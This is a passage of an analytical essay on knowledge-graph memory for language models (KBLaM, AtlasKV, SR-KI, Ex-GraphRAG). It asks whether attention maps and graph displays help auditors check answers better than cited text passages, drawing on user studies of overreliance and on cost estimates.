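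In an ordinary attention layer, each token of the prompt has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The layer compares a token's query with its own key and the keys of earlier tokens, then takes a weighted average of their values. KBLaM adds the knowledge tokens to this average. For one prompt token, the output is

*y* = [Σₘ exp(*a*ₘ)*v*ₘ + Σᵢ exp(*b*ᵢ)*u*ᵢ] / [Σₘ exp(*a*ₘ) + Σᵢ exp(*b*ᵢ)]

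The sums over *m* cover the facts, and the sums over *i* cover the prompt up to that token. The numbers *a*ₘ and *b*ᵢ measure how well the token's query matches each key, and *v*ₘ and *u*ᵢ are the values. If exp(*a*ₘ) is 6 for the location of Orrin Labs and 1 for its founding date, and the exp(*b*ᵢ) terms for the prompt add up to 3, then the location gets 6/10 of the weight.

Wang and colleagues call this rectangular attention. Prompt tokens can attend to the facts, but the facts can't attend to each other, so *N* prompt tokens and *M* facts give a table of weights with *N* rows and *M* + *N* columns. Because the facts are independent, an operator can replace the value vector for "Lyon" with one for "Turin" without changing any other vector. The facts still compete for weight. To keep a large memory from overwhelming the prompt, the system multiplies the facts' part of both sums by 100/*M*,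 so with 10,000 facts, each fact's contribution to the sums is divided by 100.

Because each triple is encoded independently, the graph's paths are lost. (Dana Ruiz, works at, Orrin Labs) and (Orrin Labs, based in, Lyon) become two unconnected pairs of vectors, and the model has to match the value of the first to the key of the second. Wang and colleagues leave multi-step questions and the use of graph structure to future work. Their tests ask for an entity's description, purpose or objectives. One entry describes Samosa Sage as a philosopher who ponders the meaning of life. The question about Dana Ruiz's city would be harder than anything in these tests because it requires combining two facts.

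Even if the file of triples is correct, the model may receive something slightly different. A knowledge token has the same size however long the text behind it, so it can lose detail. Wang and colleagues warn that this is a problem for exact names and numbers. When the facts came from emails from the energy company Enron, which differ from the training data, the model's answers kept the original meaning but changed more of the wording and details. A reader who finds "1 September" in the file therefore can't assume the model could reproduce that date.

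The vectors can also become out of date. If an employee changed "Lyon" to "Turin" in the file and forgot to run the encoder, the file would be right but the model would still use "Lyon". An auditor could detect this by encoding the file again and comparing the vectors, as long as the operator had kept the same encoder and adapters. The main experiments used an encoder that OpenAI provides as a commercial service, so the operator may not control whether it stays available.

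### What an attention map shows

Wang and colleagues call the table of attention weights "highly interpretable" and suggest treating the triples with the highest weights as supporting evidence for an answer. They take the weights from layer 15, in the middle of the model's 32 layers, and average them over the layer's 32 heads, which are parallel copies of the attention calculation. The right triple usually ranks first on made-up facts like those used in training, but less often on the Enron facts.

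As a search method, the map works about as well as BM25, a formula based on shared words. On the made-up facts, BM25 ranks the right triple first slightly more often, and the two are close at ranking it in the top five. KBLaM does better when the question uses a different name, such as "Euler's Building" for an entry called "Euler's Edifice". So the map shows fairly reliably that layer 15 has matched the question to an entry, but it doesn't show that the answer came from that entry.

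Reading the facts depends on choosing the right layer. The facts enter the model at every layer, but Wang and colleagues report in an appendix that the other layers rank the right triple less accurately. In the early layers, the vectors for different facts hardly differ, and the researchers suspect that these vectors act as general instructions for using the memory. When the researchers supplied the facts only at every tenth layer, the model no longer declined any unanswerable questions. Some of the knowledge tokens' effect therefore seems unrelated to the content of the facts.

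The attention weights also don't reflect the length of the value vectors they multiply, so a fact with a lower weight can contribute more. A fact with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 1 adds a vector of length 0.6, while a fact with a weight of 0.3 and a value vector of length 4 adds one of length 1.2. Averaging the weights across heads loses more information, since an average of 0.5 could mean that every head gave the fact a weight of 0.5, or that half the heads gave it a weight of 1 and the rest ignored it.

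There is better evidence that the answers depend on the memory as a whole. The made-up facts have little to do with the entities' names, and without the memory the model can't give sensible answers about them. To test a single triple, someone could keep the key vector for the location of Orrin Labs and swap the value from "Lyon" to "Turin". If the answer changed to "Turin", that would show it depended on that triple. This test applies the replacement test for text prompts to vectors, and it takes little computation in KBLaM because nothing else needs recomputing. Wang and colleagues present such swaps as a convenient way to update facts, but their main experiments don't measure how often the answer changes to match the new value.

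Researchers were already disputing in 2019 whether attention can serve as an explanation. Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026) summarise both sides in *Ex-GraphRAG*. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often disagree with gradient-based importance, which measures how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, argued that attention can carry explanatory information under certain conditions. Kor Sade and colleagues side with the sceptics and describe the unreliability of attention weights as the consensus.

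KBLaM uses its attention weights to compute the answer, so a fact with almost no weight in any layer or head, and a value vector of ordinary size, can't have contributed much. But a fact can have a high weight in one layer and still have little effect on the answer. An attention record that covers all layers is therefore more useful for ruling facts out than for identifying the one that mattered.

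### Larger memories

*ATLASKV* (Huang, Tsang and colleagues, 2025) extends KBLaM's method to graphs of up to a billion triples. It trains on questions with more varied relations and adds a pruning step inside the attention layers. The system sorts the keys into groups, and those groups into larger ones, then narrows the search until 16 facts remain. The other facts get a weight of exactly zero at that layer, whereas in KBLaM every fact gets at least a tiny one. A log of these 16 facts would be short enough for a person to read, but the system finds them through group keys that are pooled from many vectors and have no names.

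Huang and colleagues also judge their system by attention at layer 15, citing KBLaM's results for that choice. The table shows the percentage of times the right fact ranked first on the Enron facts and on ATLAS-CC, a more varied graph. AtlasKV's figures include pruning.

| | 10 facts | 100 facts | 1,000 facts | 10,000 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBLaM, Enron | 90.0 | 50.9 | 25.5 | 7.3 |
| AtlasKV, Enron | 100.0 | 67.3 | 41.8 | 21.8 |
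| KBLaM, ATLAS-CC | 50.0 | 23.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 |
| AtlasKV, ATLAS-CC | 100.0 | 89.1 | 61.8 | 40.0 |

Both systems used a small sentence encoder here. With a larger one, KBLaM reached 20.7% on 10,000 Enron facts, slightly above AtlasKV's 19.0%. Even with only 10,000 facts, displaying the highest-ranked one would show the wrong fact more often than not, and Huang and colleagues report that a billion triples can fit into less than 20 gigabytes of graphics memory.

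Yu, Huang and Liu (2025), in *SR-KI*, come closer to a causal test. To find the layer where facts most influence the answer, they supplied the correct facts to one layer at a time and random wrong facts to all the others. Over 100 sample questions, results were best when layer 25 of their model, Qwen2.5-7B, received the correct facts. Because they changed what each layer received and measured the answers, this is causal evidence about the layers, but it can't identify the fact behind a particular answer.

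They then trained layer 25 to give the most attention to the correct facts. The model also has to name an identifier for each fact it uses, and the memory has a separate entry for every identifier. The table compares how often the model named the right identifier with how many of the entries it needed were among those layer 25 attended to most.

| | Right identifier (%) | Needed entries ranked at the top (%) |
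|---|---|---|
| KBLaM, 100 facts | 97 | 22 |
| SR-KI, 100 facts | 98 | 98 |
| KBLaM, 1,000 facts | 78 | 5 |
| SR-KI, 1,000 facts | 95 | 94 |
| SR-KI, 40,000 facts | 69 | 80 |

With 100 facts, KBLaM gave the right identifier 97% of the time, so the information must have reached the answer even though attention at layer 25 mostly failed to show it. This counts against Yu and colleagues' reading of KBLaM's low figures in the last column as a failure to retrieve. Another layer might have shown the information better, since the researchers chose layer 25 for its influence and not for how well its attention reveals KBLaM's sources. An auditor would also have trouble knowing which layer to check.

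SR-KI's attention ranking looks much better, partly because SR-KI is trained to make it look right. That training alone would make the ranking a more plausible explanation, but not a more faithful one. However, when the memory holds more than 100 facts, SR-KI also uses the ranking at layer 25 to select the 100 facts that later layers receive. A fact outside the top 100 can't enter any later layer, although an earlier one may have used it. When Yu and colleagues turned off this selection, the share of correct identifiers fell from 95% to 82% with 1,000 facts and from 69% to 36% with 40,000. So the selection affects the answers, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the 100 remaining facts.

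The identifiers have limited use as citations. They are random and change during training, so the model can't have memorised them and has to read them from the memory. But each identifier's entry has the whole fact in its key, such as "The ID of the knowledge 'the location of Orrin Labs is Lyon'". A correct identifier shows that the model found this entry, but the word "Lyon" could still have come from somewhere else. Yu and colleagues also describe each identifier as a randomly generated uppercase letter. If that means a single letter, about 1,500 of 40,000 facts would share each letter.

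### Whole subgraphs as a soft prompt

Knowledge tokens keep the facts apart, so a program can look up which triple produced which pair of vectors. This isn't possible in systems that encode a whole subgraph at once. The best-known example is G-Retriever, which He and colleagues introduced in 2024. As Kor Sade and colleagues describe it, the system retrieves a subgraph for the question and runs it through a graph neural network. After two rounds of passing information between neighbours, the vector for Dana Ruiz contains information about both Orrin Labs and Lyon. The system then combines the nodes and converts the result into a soft prompt, which replaces readable words in the model's input and which a reader can't separate back into nodes by inspection.

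Ex-GraphRAG replaces the graph neural network with an encoder that keeps each node's contribution separate. The contribution of node *j* is

*f*(*x*ⱼ) × Σᵢ ρ(1/(1 + *d*ᵢⱼ))/*n*ᵢⱼ

Here *f* is a small neural network whose only input is the node's own text vector *x*ⱼ. The rest is a weight that depends on the shape of the subgraph. For every node *i*, *d*ᵢⱼ is the number of steps between *i* and *j*, and *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of nodes at that distance from *i*. The learned function ρ controls how quickly influence fades with distance.

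On the path from Dana Ruiz to Orrin Labs to Lyon, if ρ returns its input unchanged, the weight for Dana is 1 + 1/4 + 1/3, or about 1.58. Lyon has the same weight, and Orrin Labs has a weight of 2. The encoder adds the three contributions exactly, without estimating or sampling. An auditor could check the sum with a calculator once the encoder supplied the three values of *f*.

Even this exact score doesn't measure the effect of removing a node, which can change the encoder's output considerably even when the node's score is zero. Suppose *f* gives Orrin Labs a value of zero. Its contribution is then zero, and a user would see it as irrelevant. But removing it from the subgraph would disconnect Dana from Lyon, and if unreachable nodes are counted as zero, the weights of both would fall from 1.58 to 1.

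The sum also passes through another learned network, which converts it into the soft prompt for the language model. After that, contributions no longer simply add up. If this network responded only to totals above 1, two nodes that contributed 0.6 each would both be necessary, although each makes up half of the sum. The language model then processes the soft prompt through all its layers before it generates any text.

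Most importantly, the model also receives the same subgraph as text. It could answer entirely from the text and ignore the soft prompt, and the importance scores would look the same. Kor Sade and colleagues don't report a run without the soft prompt, or with one from a different question, so their results don't show how much the soft prompt affects the answers. They suggest using the scores to locate errors. In their view, if the scores favour relevant nodes but the answer is wrong, the encoder is working and the error occurs at a later stage. This is a sensible way to narrow the search, but a right answer with high scores for relevant nodes doesn't prove that the soft prompt helped.

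Kor Sade and colleagues tested the system on STaRK-Prime, a set of biomedical questions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the language model. The table shows Hits@1, the share of questions where the first answer was right. The single-hop column covers subgraphs extending one step from the starting nodes, and the multi-hop column covers subgraphs extending three steps.

| Encoder and text | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
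|---|---|---|
| GAT, whole subgraph | 0.297 | 0.282 |
| GCN, whole subgraph | 0.291 | 0.291 |
| GIN, whole subgraph | 0.292 | 0.341 |
| Ex-GraphRAG, whole subgraph | 0.285 | 0.293 |
| Ex-GraphRAG, 25 top-scoring nodes only | 0.257 | 0.212 |

GAT, GCN and GIN are standard graph neural networks. In the single-hop setting, the readable encoder scores 0.285, slightly below the best of the three at 0.297. The gap is wider in the multi-hop setting, at 0.293 against 0.341. Kor Sade and colleagues explain that an encoder that adds up nodes separately can't capture some interactions between them. They don't report how much the results vary between training runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be chance.

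In the last row, the language model received only the 25 nodes with the highest scores, and Hits@1 fell by 9.8% in the single-hop setting and by 27.6% in the multi-hop setting. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which nodes are needed for correct answers.

Kor Sade and colleagues attribute the fall to lost "bridge nodes", which score low but connect the important ones, as Orrin Labs does in the example above. They support this with one question, about which tablets or capsules act on the protein MAPK1. Out of 200 nodes, three account for about 60% of the total importance, and when the researchers kept only the top ten and their neighbours, the graph broke into pieces. But the top three nodes are MAPK1 and two related proteins, and the answer should be a medicine, so a user who saw those nodes would learn the question's topic but nothing about its answer.

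This suggests a simpler explanation for at least part of the fall. Cutting the list to 25 nodes may sometimes have removed the right medicine. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers could have counted how often the right medicine stayed on the list, or added a few bridge nodes back and measured the recovery. A comparison with 25 randomly chosen nodes would also show whether the scores help in choosing which nodes to keep.

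### A graph without names

In all these systems, somebody can still look up a triple or an entity behind the vectors. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (Zanarini, Ferrari and Lamma, 2026) describes a language model with an internal graph whose nodes and connections never had names. Each of the model's 16 layers has 128 nodes and a table of the connections between them, all learned in training. For every token, the layer computes where the token lies among the nodes and where it should move next, then outputs the difference.

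Zanarini and colleagues claim only that the model's explainability is "structural, not absolute". An observer can record which nodes a token moved between, but the nodes are points in a 768-dimensional space, and a token's position is usually a blend of several nodes. Someone would still have to work out what each node stands for, if it stands for anything a person would recognise.

The model clearly depends on this graph. When the memory was turned off, the model mostly repeated itself, and the share of distinct word pairs in its output fell from 0.96 to 0.08. This is stronger evidence from removal than any for a single fact in KBLaM, but the graph has no entry for Orrin Labs that an auditor could compare with N2.

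## Does a graph help people check answers better than cited text?

An auditor can check a readable triple about Orrin Labs against N2, but could also just read N2. A system that retrieves and cites plain passages already shows its sources, so the fair test of a graph is whether it helps people check answers better than those passages do.

Han and colleagues group text repositories, vector databases and knowledge graphs together as memory stored outside the model. They rate this whole group strongest on provenance, permissions and deletion logs, so on these points graphs have an advantage over model weights but not over text.

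Cited text works well for the question about Dana Ruiz. The four notes total 30 words, and anyone who reads them all will see the word "Turin". The path from Dana Ruiz to Lyon is shorter, but it leaves out N4 if the graph has two Ruiz nodes. A graph is more useful when the notes are scattered over thousands of pages and nobody can read them all.

### What each format shows

| What the reader wants to check | With a graph | With cited passages |
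|---|---|---|
| How facts from different documents connect | The path names the entity they share | The reader has to notice the shared name |
| Whether sources disagree | Two current employers appear at one node, if the system merged the names | The conflicting passage may not be among those retrieved |
| A question about the whole store, such as who works in Lyon | A query lists every match in the graph | The reader sees only the top few passages |
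| Doubts, conditions and dates | They survive only if the extractor kept them | They are usually in the sentence or near it |

The clearest gain from a graph is being able to query the whole store, since nobody can count Lyon's employees from five passages. But any form of structured data allows this. Nasir and colleagues rebuilt part of OntoKG-EQ as tables in a relational database and ran two of their five question types on it. The results matched the graph's exactly for all three stock markets, although no query returned more than two companies. Nasir and colleagues don't claim that a graph is the only way to get these functions or that it takes less work.

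### Finding errors

None of the following experiments gave one group a knowledge graph and another group cited passages for the same answers. The closest comparison of a graph with text used arithmetic. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 people to check worked solutions to school maths problems in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. Each person saw ten solutions in one of four formats, judged whether each was correct and, if not, pointed to the faulty step.

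| Format | Correct judgements (%) | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5 | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6 | about 60 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5 | about 60 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6 | 57.9 |

The graph did best on both measures, but comparing it with plain text exaggerates its effect. The interactive text also had coloured highlights, a summary of the key numbers and buttons for stepping through the solution. It scored 7.1 points higher than plain text, and the graph scored 5.0 points higher still. With about 31 people per format, some of that 5.0-point difference could be due to chance.

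These graphs were also easier to check than a knowledge graph. Each node was a number and each edge was an operation, and the original problem was shown beside them, so participants had everything they needed to find the error on the screen. In a knowledge graph, a reader can't tell a wrong triple from a right one without opening its source. Zhou and colleagues also drew on a collection in which 450 of 500 solutions had a planted error. If the participants saw a similar mix, the scores are weak evidence of how often people reject a correct solution.

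A checking aid should raise people's belief in correct answers and lower it in incorrect ones, and experiments have tested whether citations do both. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports crowdsourced tests of a chatbot that makes claims about sequences of events, with citations that link to the steps of the analysis and their results. Compared with no explanation, the citations made people rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate. People also rated incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with the program code. According to the same paper, Kim et al. found a similar pattern for general questions with clickable web sources, especially when the interface also highlighted inconsistencies.

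*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares three aids for checking AI answers: the full PDF, the retrieved passages and an explanation written by a language model. When an answer was a list or summary, accuracy was lower with the passages or the explanation than with the PDF, though the paper describes the difference as only numerical. Many questions for a graph memory need a combined answer of this kind. A graph path is even more condensed than a passage, so it might make such answers harder to check unless the reader can open the surrounding text.

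People in that test trusted the explanations no more than the PDF or the passages, but the explanations seemed to make them trust the AI that had written the answer more. For lists and summaries, they also relied more on its answer. An earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), compared passages with model-written explanations for fact-checking. The rest of its title is "Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong". Graph systems that turn a path into a fluent paragraph may have the same problem, since the reader then sees a model's prose instead of the triples.

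### Trust in wrong answers

The most direct evidence on graph displays comes from LinkQ, which uses a language model to turn questions into SPARQL queries. LinkQ draws each query as a small graph, lists its entities and relations, and shows a diagram of the stage the system has reached. In a test of 120 questions, its accuracy ranged from 92% for comparisons to 54% for "intersection" questions, so users had many errors to catch.

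Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, watched 14 practitioners use LinkQ on Wikidata and on a graph of cybersecurity data. They warned the participants that LinkQ could be wrong and showed them a question that produced an unexpected result. The interface had caution icons, and the researchers deliberately included questions that LinkQ tended to get wrong.

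Participants still found reasons to accept wrong answers. When LinkQ gave *Gladiator* as the best picture of 2023, one remembered that the film was old but suggested that the recent sequel might explain the answer. When LinkQ wrongly found no vulnerabilities for Google Chrome, another reasoned that such a well-supported browser probably had none. An empty result is especially risky because users can mistake it for the result of a complete search.

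Participants made different mistakes depending on their experience with knowledge graphs. Those with little experience almost never looked at a query before running it. Experts studied the query graph and tended to believe the answer if the graph matched the query they had in mind. One expert was certain, before running the query, that the answer would be right. But a well-formed query can still contain the wrong entity or run on a graph with missing data, and people can't detect either problem from the query's shape.

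Li and colleagues suspect that the diagram of LinkQ's progress, which was the participants' favourite feature, did the most to create false confidence. But the study had no group without the displays, and it didn't measure accuracy or time. Three of the 14 participants had also helped with the early design of LinkQ. The study is good evidence that knowledgeable people can trust a wrong answer because of a tidy display, but it can't show how often this happens or whether cited text would have been better.

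To check answers, seven participants followed links to the entries behind an answer, and five looked up related facts, such as the full cast of a film. Four accepted answers without further checks. Participants were less confident in an answer when they couldn't follow a link to verify it. One would have been happy without the query graph as long as there was a source to click on, so cited text would have been enough for that person.

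People often say they want graph displays. In *A Preliminary Roadmap for LLMs as Assistants* (2024), 11 of 20 practitioners wanted visualizations from the graph to justify a model's output. In *LinkQ* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the system, every participant said the entity table and query graph gave them confidence in the model's queries. Given the later study's results, that confidence may be as much a problem as a benefit. One participant in the earlier test sometimes forgot which parts of the screen came from the graph and which came from the language model.

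Nasir and colleagues showed 17 volunteers eight findings from OntoKG-EQ, each first alone and then with its supporting evidence. With the evidence, average trust rose from 2.93 to 5.79 on a seven-point scale, and ratings of how completely the finding was justified rose from 2.10 to 5.44. Because everyone saw each finding without evidence first, some of the increase may come from the order.

Nobody in that study had to find an error, so the ratings don't measure whether a volunteer would have noticed the wrong KSE-100 values, which also had a trace. Nasir and colleagues accept that their results show preference, not better auditing. They have prepared a second study with 12 tasks to measure decision accuracy, source identification and time, but it has no participants yet.

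Other evidence suggests that a clear display can reduce blind trust. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that people followed wrong AI advice less often when explanations were highlights than when they were written out, on both medium and hard tasks. This probably differs from the LinkQ result because a highlight can make the mistake itself easier to see, while a query graph does this only for the query. By the same logic, a path might help people notice that a system used Dana's birthplace instead of her workplace, but not that it missed N4.

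An average score can hide this kind of harm. Suppose two groups each check 100 answers, 80 of which are right. The group with cited text accepts 72 of the right answers and rejects 10 of the wrong ones. The group with a graph accepts 78 of the right answers but rejects only 4 of the wrong ones. Both groups make 82 correct judgements, but the graph group accepts 16 wrong answers, compared with 10 for the cited-text group. A study that reported only accuracy would show no difference, and one that reported only trust would probably make the graph look better.

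A direct experiment would give three groups of readers the same answers, based on the same source documents. One group would see cited passages, another a path through the graph, and the third a path with a link from each triple to its passage. The answers would need to contain several kinds of error, because each format should make different errors hard to spot. Readers who see only the path should have trouble noticing a dropped "may" or two entities wrongly merged, while those who see only passages should have trouble checking a connection between two facts that no passage states.

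### From two edges to two hundred nodes

A path can help only if it is short. The table below uses the earlier estimate of ten seconds to check one triple, which is optimistic if the reader also has to open the source.

| What the reader checks | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The path from Dana Ruiz to Lyon | 2 triples | 20 seconds |
| Three paths of three steps, the most Think-on-Graph usually keeps | Up to 9 triples | 90 seconds |
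| A typical SubgraphRAG selection | 100 triples | 17 minutes |
| The Ex-GraphRAG subgraph about MAPK1, if connected | 200 nodes, at least 199 edges | 33 minutes or more |

Reading five 100-word passages takes about two minutes at 250 words a minute. That is slower than checking the two-edge path but much faster than checking all 100 triples in SubgraphRAG's full selection. Most readers wouldn't check every triple. They would look for the two that seem to answer the question and trust the rest, so they may overlook a triple that gives Dana a second employer.

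An interface can show the short path first and keep the larger subgraph behind a button. This only works if the system can identify which triples mattered, and Ex-GraphRAG's scores were not a reliable way to do that.

LinkQ could show query results as a graph or a table, and all 14 participants chose the table as their main view. Some thought the graph would look good in a slide presentation. One said the graph would be more useful if it added related facts beyond the query results, which would make it a tool for exploring rather than checking. So even people who work with knowledge graphs may prefer to read their contents in a table.

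### Better answers, with or without readable relations

A graph that is no easier to check than cited text could still be worthwhile if it led to fewer wrong answers. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Complex Question Answering using Simple Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Wedge, Stutter and colleagues (2026) tested simple graph tools on MoNaCo, a set of complex questions based on Wikipedia. The tools could halve the number of hallucinated answers, and the version that used them was the most truthful of the three compared. This may help someone who checks answers more than any way of displaying the evidence, because it leaves fewer errors to catch.

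Most gains over text are smaller. KGCaRe and HippoRAG beat text retrieval by only a few points, and in both cases the system's developers ran the test. *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (Chen, Razkenari and colleagues, 2026) looks at basic text retrieval alongside graph and agent systems, and finds that retrieving more material doesn't improve answers in proportion.

In *Dissecting GraphRAG*, Nishida, Munne and colleagues (2026) tested the stages of graph construction separately on two sets of factual questions. They found that good triple extraction is critical because the graph's accuracy and coverage can become the bottleneck. Any comparison of a graph with text therefore depends on the extractor, so a general verdict is hard to justify.

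A graph can also improve retrieval without containing statements a person could read as facts. *Corpus-Guided Dual-Path Propagation for Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds that several graph methods beat conventional text retrieval. One of them is LinearRAG, whose graph has no extracted relations. The paper's method, NexusRAG, improves on LinearRAG by 2% to 3% on three question sets.

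In a graph without relation labels, a reader might see a link between Dana Ruiz and Orrin Labs but not whether she works there, owns it or once turned it down. Good retrieval results for such graphs suggest that the links account for much of the success in finding evidence, and that the readable labels, which would help a person, are to some extent optional for retrieval. These results don't show that the graphs are interpretable.

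The passages that complete a chain can also look irrelevant to a person. *Corpus-Guided Dual-Path Propagation* notes that evidence connecting two facts may match the question's wording less closely. N2, for example, doesn't mention Dana Ruiz, so a reader who sees it in a list of citations may wonder why it is there. A path would immediately show the connection, which is a good reason to include one alongside the cited text.

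Yang and colleagues write in their survey that graph-based agent memories have shown "superior performance" in tasks such as keeping long conversations coherent and reducing hallucinations, but a survey's general statement isn't enough to establish this. Companies that sell memory systems often publish scores on common tests such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval, which contain questions about long conversations. A score supports the case for graphs only if the flat memory used the same model, conversations and amount of retrieved text. Otherwise, a better prompt or a longer input could explain the difference. The tests of Zep described earlier came from the company that sells it.

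### Scores that miss the evidence

Even a fair comparison of accuracy can miss whether an auditor can trace an answer to its evidence. Nasir and colleagues describe a 2026 conference paper by Ahmad and Khan, *Evaluating GraphRAG for traceable and interpretable question answering*. When Ahmad and Khan removed graph retrieval from a system, its answers scored as well as before on word overlap with the reference answers, but the traceable evidence was gone. They also found that BLEU and ROUGE, two standard overlap scores, correlate only weakly with how well the graph supports an answer.

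An overlap score doesn't depend on where a word came from, so removing the graph won't lower it if the model already knows the answer. Two other papers support this part of the finding. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports that unconstrained frontier models generally got better overlap scores on scientific questions, and attributes this to what the models had learned in training rather than to the retrieved text. In *RAGXplain* (2025), changes to several retrieval systems brought in more of the needed evidence on every dataset and made the answers more factual, but word overlap fell on two of the datasets, with F1 down by as much as 0.12.

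Ahmad and Khan also found that traceable evidence disappears when the graph is removed, but this has to happen if "traceable evidence" means links to the graph. As Nasir and colleagues summarise it, the result shows that overlap scores can't detect the loss of a trace. It leaves open whether something other than a graph could provide one. A useful comparison would replace the graph with cited passages and count how many answers a person could still trace to a source.

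*When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) uses a better set of measures. It separately scores how much of the necessary evidence the system retrieved, whether the answer is accurate, whether its claims fit the context, and whether it covers all the relevant points. None of these measures how long a person needs to confirm an answer, so a graph could score higher on all of them and still take longer to check than cited text.

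### What the graph costs

Unlike indexing passages, extracting a graph from text takes many language model calls before anyone asks a question. *CausalRAG2* (2026), which presents another graph method, reports the tokens used to build the graph, per 1,000 tokens of source text, separately from those used to answer questions. A figure for answering alone would leave out the building step, which for many graphs is the largest source of extra computation. The "modest increase in token usage" that Wedge and colleagues report should therefore be read together with the computation used to build their graph.

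The more questions a graph is used to answer, the fewer tokens its construction adds per question. If an extractor reads a collection of one million tokens once and writes 500,000 tokens, building the graph takes 1.5 million tokens. That is 15,000 tokens per question for 100 questions, but only 15 per question for 100,000. Repeated extraction prompts, community summaries, and rebuilding the graph when documents change would all raise these figures.

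Searching a finished graph can be fast. On a graph of 1.1 million triples, two of Nasir and colleagues' prepared queries took 0.47 and 0.69 seconds, and loading the data took about 14 seconds. Their data came from spreadsheets, and no language model had to write the queries. A system that calls a model at each step of the search would need extra time for those calls, and more if a query failed and the model had to rewrite it.

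Human review can take far more time than either. In the maths experiment, the interactive graph saved people about 7 seconds per problem compared with plain text. If a knowledge graph saved readers as much time per answer, they would have to check more than 150,000 answers to make up for the 300 hours needed to review HippoRAG's MuSiQue graph. Reviewing only a sample leaves most of the errors in the graph, and readers need the source text to catch them.
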